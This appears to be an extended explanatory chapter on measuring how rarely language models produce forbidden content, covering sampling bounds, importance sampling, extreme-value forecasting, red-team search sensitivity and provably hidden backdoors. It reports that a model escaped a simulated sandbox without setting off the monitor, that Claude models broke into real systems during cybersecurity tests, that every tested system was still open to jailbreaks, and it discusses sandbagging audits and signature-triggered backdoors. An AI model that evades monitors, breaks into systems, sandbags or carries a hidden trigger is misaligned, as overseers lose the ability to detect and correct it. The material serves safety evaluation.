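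Some systems record the writing process. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online editor that logs typing, deletions, pasted text, use of the built-in AI assistant, and each time the writer leaves and returns to the page. The system can then issue a certificate with a digital signature, which lets others check that nobody has altered the signed parts. A reader can replay the session and see how much of the text the writer typed, pasted or took from the assistant.

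Software can now operate an editor as a person would, so Humanly also has a program that looks for automated typing. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 17 sessions by people and 20 in which an AI agent controlled the browser. It flagged 17 of the agent sessions and none of the human ones. With so few human sessions, a program that wrongly flagged 16% of them on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none. If we take the results at face value, human sessions are about 7 times as likely to pass as agent sessions, so a pass is evidence that a person did the typing.

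That typist may still be copying. Zhu and colleagues state that a writer can transcribe a machine's text from another device or dictate it, and the certificate can't rule this out. The log records that the writer left the page but not what they looked at, and reading from a phone beside the keyboard would leave no trace in it. A certificate is therefore good evidence about what happened inside the editor, but only weak evidence about where the ideas and sentences came from.

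Recording every keystroke also has drawbacks for honest writers. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, people who used the editor to write rated it lower on average than those who only inspected its certificates, and some were uneasy about the recording. Typing rhythms can identify a person and may reveal signs of illness or stress.

Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, tries to solve the privacy problem. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Condrey's system, the writer's own computer measures the typing rhythm and takes a fingerprint of the document about every 30 seconds. It also runs a chain of calculations that take a minimum amount of time, so nobody can fake an hour's work in a minute. It then proves that the measurements lie within the normal human range and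 that the chain is intact. The person checking the proof sees only whether each checkpoint passes. The proof is meant to show that some human composed the text, but not which one, so an author who wants credit must add a signature.

Condrey, who works at the company Writerslogic, also tries to catch people who retype a machine's text, using the fact that people revise less when copying than when composing. In the data Condrey used, the share of revisions was 0.23 for composing and 0.02 for copying. At the threshold Condrey reports, the check rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of retypers, so a genuine writer was about 15 times as likely to pass as a retyper. The genuine writers it rejects could include people who draft by hand and type up the result, and a copyist who imitated normal revision would presumably pass more often. Condrey leaves open the case of an author who mixes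 their own writing with pasted machine text.

Condrey also calculates that, with additional checks, fewer than one in a trillion sessions with forged typing data would pass. The calculation treats a session as 96 independent checkpoints and multiplies together the chances of passing each one. But an attacker who has found a way past the first few checkpoints would probably get past the rest too, so the real chance could be far higher. Condrey tested the system only against simulated attackers, and proposes that an independent team try to break it.

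### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

A dispute over another literary prize in 2026 shows how organisers use this kind of evidence. On 12 May the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Readers soon accused Nazir of having used AI. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, which flagged Nazir's story and those of two other writers as involving at least "some" use of AI.

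*Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. Desai and colleagues defend the idea as only a few months early, because today's best models match specialised detectors. But a chatbot's opinion in May was probably much weaker evidence than one would be now. In their tests of prose, GPT-5.2, from 2025, averaged 75% accuracy, while Fable 5.2, which came out after the dispute, averaged 94%.

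The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' word. Its director-general, Farook (2026), wrote in a statement of 19 May, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI. The Foundation did not use detectors because they make mistakes and because it would need the authors' consent to submit their unpublished fiction to one. Until a reliable method existed, Farook added, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". The need for consent was a good reason not to scan thousands of entries, but a weaker reason not to test the winning stories, which *Granta* had already published and whose authors the Foundation could have asked.

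The Foundation then spent a month reviewing the winning stories, still without detectors. It discussed the creative process with each regional winner and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook (2026) announced on 22 June that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir later won the overall prize from a field of 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

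The review gave the Foundation a better basis for its decision than a detector's label or the writers' assurances alone. Drafts and interviews can expose an author who pasted in a finished story and can't explain it, but are less able to expose one who worked with a model over several weeks and understood the result. Farook lists the kinds of evidence but not what they showed, so outsiders can't judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Pangram's label is also hard to weigh, because "some" use of AI can include light editing, and detectors make more mistakes with such mixed labels than with a plain verdict of "AI".

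To take the prize away, the Foundation needed good evidence that the writer had broken the rules. Its review supports the decision to keep the award more firmly than it supports the statement that no AI was used. People have also asked whether bias affects who comes under suspicion. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that they are asking because all the authors accused in that year's literary prize disputes were nonwhite.

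Despite the review, *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize, whose winners it had published since 2012. The Foundation began discussing with other organisations how literary prizes might use detectors. In November, the Caine Prize started requiring declarations about AI from publishers and shortlisted writers. A declaration is not evidence of how someone wrote a story, but it makes the rules clear before any dispute.

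## Estimating from samples how often a model produces some content

A tester can run a model a thousand times to see what it produces, which isn't feasible with the author of a disputed story. These runs can't prove that the model never produces some content, but the tester can use them to estimate how often it does, or at least to set an upper limit.

"Never" is rarely true, because plain sampling leaves a tiny chance that a model will recite the novel's paragraph even when asked for a soup recipe. A filter that blocks the exact words makes that chance zero for every prompt. Top-k sampling makes it zero only for prompts where, at some point in the paragraph, the next token isn't among the k most probable. Where the chance isn't zero, a developer can claim only that the model produces the paragraph less often than some stated rate.

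A rate also has to refer to a stated population of prompts, called the input distribution, from which testers draw their test prompts. A model might recite the paragraph once in ten million ordinary customer requests, but once in three requests that quote the paragraph's opening sentence. Both rates would be correct, so a developer who publishes either one has to say which requests it covers.

### The rule of three

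Suppose a share p of a model's answers contain the forbidden content, and a tester draws n answers independently. Each answer is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A tester who finds no bad answers in n samples can report an upper bound on the true rate of bad answers with 95% confidence. If the true rate were above this bound, the test would have found at least one bad answer more than 95% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For example, a surgeon whose first 100 patients had no complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%.

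Kaur credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes their 1983 article as a classic warning against concluding that a risk is zero because nobody has seen the event yet.

For a popular chatbot, even a very low rate means many cases. If none of 10,000 sampled answers contain the content, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03%. At a billion requests a day, that would allow up to 300,000 answers that do contain it.

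| Clean answers in the test | Highest rate still possible, at 95% confidence | Bad answers a day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The first two rows give the sizes of two of the eight public sets of harmful prompts that Kaur examined, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, it has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in another set, StrongREJECT. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. For a true rate of 1%, it takes 299, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

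Clopper and Pearson published an exact method in 1934 that works for any number of bad answers. Its upper bound is the rate at which a result this good or better would happen 5% of the time. One bad answer in 10,000 raises the upper bound only from 0.03% to about 0.047%, but it also raises the lower bound from zero to about 0.0005%. If all the answers are clean, the lower bound stays at zero and the upper bound stays above zero, however many answers are sampled.

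The 95% means that if many testers used this method, at least 95% of their bounds would be above the true rates. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out, this isn't the probability that the rate is below the bound in a particular case, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. The tester must fix the number of samples in advance. Someone who starts again after every bad answer and reports only the first clean run of 10,000 has shown very little.

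The samples also have to be independent, and in large tests they often aren't. A tester might collect 10,000 answers by running 100 prompts 100 times each. Suppose the model always gives a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts in the input distribution and never to the rest. With 10,000 different prompts, the tester would be practically certain to include a harmful one. With 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance of missing them all, however many times each prompt is run. If that happens, all 10,000 answers are harmless, but the bound on the share of harmful prompts is about 3%, not 0.03%. Rewording the same few prompts causes a milder form of the problem, since the variants probably succeed or fail together.

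Finally, a person or program has to recognise the bad answers. If the judge misses one in five, the upper bound on how often they occur, after 10,000 apparently clean answers, rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%.

### Flight software and driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to testing life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would also give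 only a crude estimate of the rate.

Language models are much easier to copy, and a test can be shorter than a flight, but models also handle far more requests. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the expected number of bad answers over some period is below one. By the rule of three, the developer needs to run three times as many tests as there will be requests in that period, without getting a single bad answer. For a year at a billion requests a day, that is about 1.1 trillion tests, and someone has to judge every answer.

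In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

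A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would very probably fail this test. We should expect it to have three deaths in 275 million miles, and the chance of it having none is only 5%. To have an even chance of passing, a fleet would need a death rate less than a quarter of the human one. Similarly, a model that produces bad answers 0.03% of the time will usually fail a test designed to show that its rate is no higher than that.

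A test that allows for some deaths is fairer but much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they were safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. The fleet could drive that far in two months.

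Kalra and Paddock recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, but warned that some uncertainty would remain when the public started using the cars. Similarly, a developer can use sampling to establish before release that a fairly common failure has become uncommon, but the rarest failures may appear only after people start using the model.

### Exploring the tree of possible answers

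A tester who can see the model's probabilities can learn more about a single prompt than one who sees only a list of clean answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible answers as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and each complete path is an answer with its own probability. If a tester could follow every path and have a judge label every answer, the probabilities of the harmful answers would add up to the exact chance of harm. But there are too many paths to follow, since even a choice of only ten tokens at each step gives 10¹²⁸ paths of 128 tokens.

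Exploring a small part of the tree can still prove a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. Suppose a tester finds one harmful answer with a probability of 0.00001 and another with a probability of 0.000004. The total chance is then at least 0.000014, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Each further harmful answer the tester finds raises this bound. The bound has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

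To get an upper bound from the tree, the tester subtracts the probabilities of harmless answers from 1, which is far slower. Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful as soon as it contains harmful content, whatever comes next, so a few words can be enough to classify every answer that begins with them. But the tester has to follow each harmless answer to its end, because harm may come later, and each complete answer is improbable. If each token of a 128-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1.4 in a million, so checking it lowers the upper bound only from 1 to 0.9999986. A useful upper bound therefore requires either exploring nearly the whole tree or making a statistical assumption, such as the independence of samples that the rule of three relies on.

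To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output. They compared the activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then explored the more probable branches whose activations were more like those for the harmful answers. If the activations are a poor guide to harm, the search finds less harm and the lower bound is weaker but still correct.

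They tried four requests, each under ten combinations of sampling settings, and limited each method to 1,000 generated tokens per combination. Ordinary sampling never produced a harmful answer.

| Model and request | Upper bounds from ordinary sampling | Highest proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 25–28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 3.8–5.2% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
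| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 9.2–9.4% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 8.6–11.9% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The upper bounds are weak because 1,000 tokens contain few answers. A bound of 26%, for example, corresponds to only twelve answers. For the bomb request, the bounds put the rate between about one in 1.7 million and one in 20. Ordinary sampling could lower the upper bound, but bringing it down to the current lower bound would take about 5 million answers, all without the content.

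The search also found specific examples of harmful answers. In one experiment, it found an odd token that was consistently among the ten most probable but had little chance of being sampled. When it was sampled, the model went on to give a harmful answer. An ordinary test of any realistic size would miss such an answer.

The proof depends on what the judge counts as harmful. For the Wi-Fi request, the judge was a list of three program names, one of which is a common networking tool. An answer that named this tool counted as harmful even if it warned that using it for hacking was illegal. The proven lower bound is therefore on how often the model names one of those programs, which may be more often than it gives answers that would help someone break into a network. The bound also applies only to one prompt under one set of sampling settings.

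### Rates too low to sample

When bad outputs are rare, nearly all ordinary samples are clean. Importance sampling draws more heavily from cases where a bad output is likely, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

Suppose a model produces some output only after prompts that contain a certain phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it. The tester builds a test set in which half of the prompts do. Such prompts are 500,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each bad output counts as only 1/500,000 of a case. If 200 of 1,000 test prompts produce the output, the estimated rate is

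(200 / 1,000) × (1 / 500,000) = 0.0000004,

or four in ten million. With ordinary prompts, the tester would need 2.5 million on average to see the output once.

This works only if the test prompts cover every kind of prompt that triggers the output. If a second, equally rare phrase also triggers it, a test set of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly not contain that phrase. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. The method is still correct on average over many test sets, but only because the occasional set that includes the second phrase would give an estimate thousands of times too high.

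The tester must also know how probable each test prompt is in the input distribution, and nobody knows this for the requests people send to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial inputs with each token drawn independently, such as strings of random English words. They estimated how often a given token would be the model's most probable next token, using very small models with one, two or four layers. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

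Their importance-sampling methods calculate which input tokens raise the target's score and draw those tokens more often. These methods gave the best estimates, but they need to find at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also wanted a method that could estimate a rate without finding such an input. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit result, but it is easy to estimate that random inputs would give it about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries.

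Activation extrapolation, an alternative to importance sampling, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would land in the region that produces the target. The better of its two versions splits each record into two parts and combines the first part of one record with the second part of another, so 65,000 records give more than four billion combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true. The method performed worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

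To produce this ranking, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. They did this because their scoring formula could not handle estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a formula that accepts zeros. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and returned zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for those targets.

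Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It simulates activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, varies them slightly and repeats the process. If each round keeps one in ten, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion, though each round only has to measure a one-in-ten chance. This method was less biased than the earlier activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from target to target. Some of its estimates were far too low because the real activations didn't fit the formula it uses for their distribution.

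The new method did best or tied for first when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. Activation extrapolation did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily. For a developer who wants to give an assurance, an estimate that is too high seems the safer mistake, and zero is the worst answer because people will read it as "never". But none of these methods is ready to support such an assurance. The tests used tiny models and single-token outputs, which a developer could block. Even the true rates were uncertain, because an output with a one-in-a-billion chance would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

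Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers. They take a fixed request and alter the model's activations so that it refuses less. They then draw 1,000 answers from the altered model and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The tester can calculate both probabilities, so the method doesn't require knowing how common each prompt is. In their tests, the estimates had much lower errors than those from ordinary sampling, especially for the rarest behaviour. But the result is an estimate, not a proven bound, and it covers only the requests the tester chose.

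### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

A tester can learn little from a clean answer about how likely a bad one was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. This probability can be above zero even if every answer the tester sees is clean. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability among many more queries.

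They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. For each of the ten highest-scoring queries, they take the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the top query and 10/1,000 for the tenth. They plot the logarithms of these shares against the scores, fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it. The point where the line reaches a share of 1/100,000 gives the score to expect from the worst of 100,000 queries, and reversing the formula turns that score back into a probability.

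The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

This means that the probability's exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line puts the worst of 100 queries at 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 at 10⁻⁴, so that the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast exponent is then a third smaller again for 10,000 queries, at 2.67, and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would succeed about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000.

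To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In the main experiments, they measured the probability that one of four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would respond with a particular harmful sentence. Using 900 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of these cases. Across all the settings in which they forecast the highest probability, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time.

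Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. In most of these cases, the forecast and the actual probability were probably both tiny, since the average absolute difference was below 0.02. Still, about a third of the forecasts would have made the model look safer than it was. Unlike the rule of three, the method also gives no confidence level, so a developer would need to add a generous margin.

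The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 people each send a query that has a one in 50,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them gets the instructions. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it could be high even when no single query was likely to produce harmful output.

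The probability of one exact sentence is easy to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each one for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The keyword's frequency is closer to what a developer needs to know, but measuring it takes much more computation.

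Extrapolating from a fitted line is risky when nobody can test the prediction. Butler and Finelli examined a similar method for software, in which engineers plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. For one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted line predicted that the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could confirm the prediction.

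Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts because none extended beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a day's billion requests would extend to a million times the size of the test. They expect the line to continue that far, but say that generating enough queries to check would be prohibitively expensive. They suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as real requests arrive.

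This would also help with their assumption that the test queries and the later ones come from the same input distribution. Past requests or a small trial with real users can supply suitable test queries, but people find new uses for a model over time. The assumption fails completely when an adversary rewrites a prompt after every refusal, because each attempt depends on the last and the prompt that finally works may be one that random sampling would almost never produce.

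## Searching for a prompt that makes the model produce the content

Suppose a developer samples a model's responses to three billion ordinary requests and never sees a forbidden paragraph. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the model recites it less than once in a billion ordinary requests. Someone who wants the paragraph then searches for an afternoon and finds a prompt that produces it every time. The developer's figure may still be correct, because hardly anyone else would type that prompt.

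The developer measured an average over the input distribution. If a share w(x) of all requests consists of the prompt x, and the model produces the content with probability p(x) when given that prompt, then

average rate = Σ w(x) · p(x).

An adversary wants the prompt with the largest p(x), however rare it is in ordinary use. The average limits this maximum only weakly. No term in the sum can be larger than the whole sum, so

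p(x) ≤ average rate / w(x).

If the average is below one in a billion, p(x) must be below one in a million for a prompt that makes up one request in a thousand. For a prompt that makes up one request in 10¹⁵, the formula gives a limit of one million, which doesn't constrain p(x) because a probability can't exceed 1.

The average goes out of date if the adversary posts the prompt online. If one request in 10,000 then uses it, the model recites the paragraph at least once in 10,000 requests.

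### Who searches, and for how long

Because sampling doesn't settle whether a model ever produces the content, red-teamers search for a prompt that makes it do so. If they find one, others can check it. After a failed search, readers can only judge how likely the search was to find a working prompt if one existed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to a December 2025 government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

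What searchers can find depends on their access as much as their time. People who have a model's weights can see the probability of the content rise as they get closer to a working prompt, while people who use the public product see only its answers. A search of the product that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nobody could get the content from a downloaded copy. Conversely, customers may be unable to reproduce a failure that testers find with the filters off.

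Programs now carry out many of these searches. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could make such searches more efficient by helping a tester decide which of several query-writing models should get more computing time.

Someone also has to notice when a prompt works. In July 2026 AISI described a program that searches transcripts for attempts to cheat. The institute adjusted the program several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI reported the counts as lower bounds because the program could still miss cases.

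The judge's job is getting harder when it sees only a model's actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, describes an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs for Mythos 5.2. A search that relied on this monitor would have recorded those escapes as clean runs.

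### What an unsuccessful search is worth

If 100 of 200 models have a failure that some prompt would expose, a search with a sensitivity of 60% finds it in 60 of them and misses it in 40. The search also finds nothing in the 100 models without a failure, so 40 of the 140 models that pass, or 29%, have a failure the search missed.

In general, let π be the probability that a failure exists, as judged before the search, and s the chance that the search would find it. If the search never reports a failure that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives

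P(failure exists, given a clean search) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

| Probability of a failure before the search | After a clean search with 30% sensitivity | With 60% | With 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 31% |

A 50% starting probability that some bypass exists is probably too low, given that AISI found one in every system it tested. If we start from 90%, and a search that would detect a bypass 60% of the time finds nothing, there is still a 78% chance that one exists.

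Sensitivity also falls as models improve. Suppose a skilled team takes ten hours on average to find a certain kind of failure, and that the time follows an exponential distribution. A search of t hours then has a sensitivity of 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 59% for nine hours. If a new model makes such failures forty times as hard to find, nine hours gives a sensitivity of about 2%. Finding no failure in the new model in nine hours is good news for the developer, but it is almost no evidence that the failure has gone.

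A second search that finds nothing helps only if it could have caught failures the first one missed. If there is a 50% chance that a failure exists, and a search would find it 60% of the time, one search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 29%. Two independent searches would both miss an existing failure only 16% of the time, so a second search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 14%. If both teams know the same techniques, the second may be able to find only the failures that the first would have found, in which case the chance stays at 29%.

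### Planted faults

When a search finds no failures, that result alone doesn't show the search's sensitivity, which is the share of existing failures it would find. Someone other than the searchers can measure this by planting failures and counting how many the searchers find. For example, a developer could train each of twenty copies of a model to print a harmless code word in response to a different kind of request, then give the copies to the red team without saying what the requests are. If the team finds 12 of the 20, its estimated sensitivity is 60%.

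Twenty copies give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 36% to 81%, so the 29% in the example could be anything from 16% to 39%. The developer has to plant more faults to narrow this range.

Programmers do something similar in mutation testing, where they make small deliberate errors in copies of a program and count how many their tests catch. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a way to estimate how many of these errors a testing method would catch if it ran indefinitely. The estimate helps separate faults that need more time from faults that need a different method. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting whether a language model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability.

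The planted faults have to resemble the real ones. A team that finds every code word triggered by a single plain request may still miss a failure that appears only late in a long conversation. Nobody knows what the undiscovered failures look like, so judging the resemblance always involves some guesswork.

Real failures that testers already know about can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, in which the model also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search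 found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

A search with a sensitivity of only 47% would still find all four incidents about 5% of the time. The four incidents were also alike, since they all happened in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search. The result is good evidence that the company didn't overlook many more incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

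### Failures that turned up only once

A search that finds some failures also provides evidence about the ones it missed. If nearly every kind of failure has turned up many times, there is probably little left to find. If most have turned up once, the next prompt may well reveal another. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number:

chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure ≈ f₁ / n,

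where n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random expose 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

This works because, if we shuffle the 10,000 results, the last one has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the twelve failures without a duplicate. If it is, none of the first 9,999 prompts revealed that kind of failure. The 10,000th prompt therefore had about a 0.12% chance of revealing a new kind of failure, and the next prompt has almost the same chance.

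If the search finds no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, although the rule of three would still allow a rate of 0.03%. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme avoided this problem by counting every kind of behaviour instead of only the failures. The paper studies fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. In one experiment, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a program that reads images and counted the different paths that the inputs took through the program's code.

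| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

A crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance that the next input crashes the program can't be higher than the chance that it takes a new path. Böhme quotes Dijkstra's remark about testing and argues that tests can, after all, show the absence of bugs "with a certain likelihood", but this likelihood applies only to the next input, and Dijkstra was talking about all inputs. AFL was trying about 1,400 inputs a second, so even with a chance of 8 in ten million per input, it would find a new path every 15 minutes on average.

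The shuffling argument fails if each trial depends on earlier ones. The fuzzer AFL keeps the inputs that opened new paths and alters them further, so its results would not look the same in a different order. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the resulting bias shrank as the fuzzer ran longer.

Red-teamers adapt much more than AFL does, and their habits can raise or lower the estimate. If a tester finds a failure and tries ten variations of the prompt, the same failure will recur and no longer count towards f₁, so the estimate falls although the tester has explored nothing new. A tester who drops each failure after one success and looks for a different one will see almost every kind exactly once, which makes the estimate too high.

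For a language model, the tester must also decide which answers are of the same kind. If every new wording counts as a new kind, nearly all long answers are unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "harmful" and "harmless", the estimate is zero when the search finds nothing harmful. Whatever the tester chooses, the estimate covers only the inputs that this search could have tried. In Böhme's experiment, those were the inputs AFL could make from its starting files. For a red team, they might be the English prompts that its members can think of.

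### Triggers that no search can find

An attacker who controls a model's training can add a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever the input contains a certain trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to find by testing, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

Their method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and the proof assumes that there is no efficient way to do this. Modern signature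 schemes are designed so that a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take more than 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

Somebody who can read the model's code and weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from people who have the weights and the training data. It works only for a simpler kind of model, in which training starts from a set of random features. The attacker tampers with the randomness, and telling the result from untampered randomness would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The researchers concluded that, under such assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", where classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories.

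Later research has shown where such backdoors are possible. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes two results that favour the attacker. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues hid a cryptographic trigger by writing it directly into a model's weights. In 2025, Christiano and colleagues showed that an attacker who can freely choose what the model computes can create a backdoor that resists every efficient defence. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed the same year that, for some mathematically simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without ever detecting it.

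Kaneko's own result is about attackers who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data, as in most research on backdoors in language models. If training on these examples teaches the model the secret rule for recognising the trigger, the same training would teach it to a defender's model. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule, while a rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. Experiments on four language models fitted this argument. When the rule was easy, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded more often as the number of examples grew, but when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance level.

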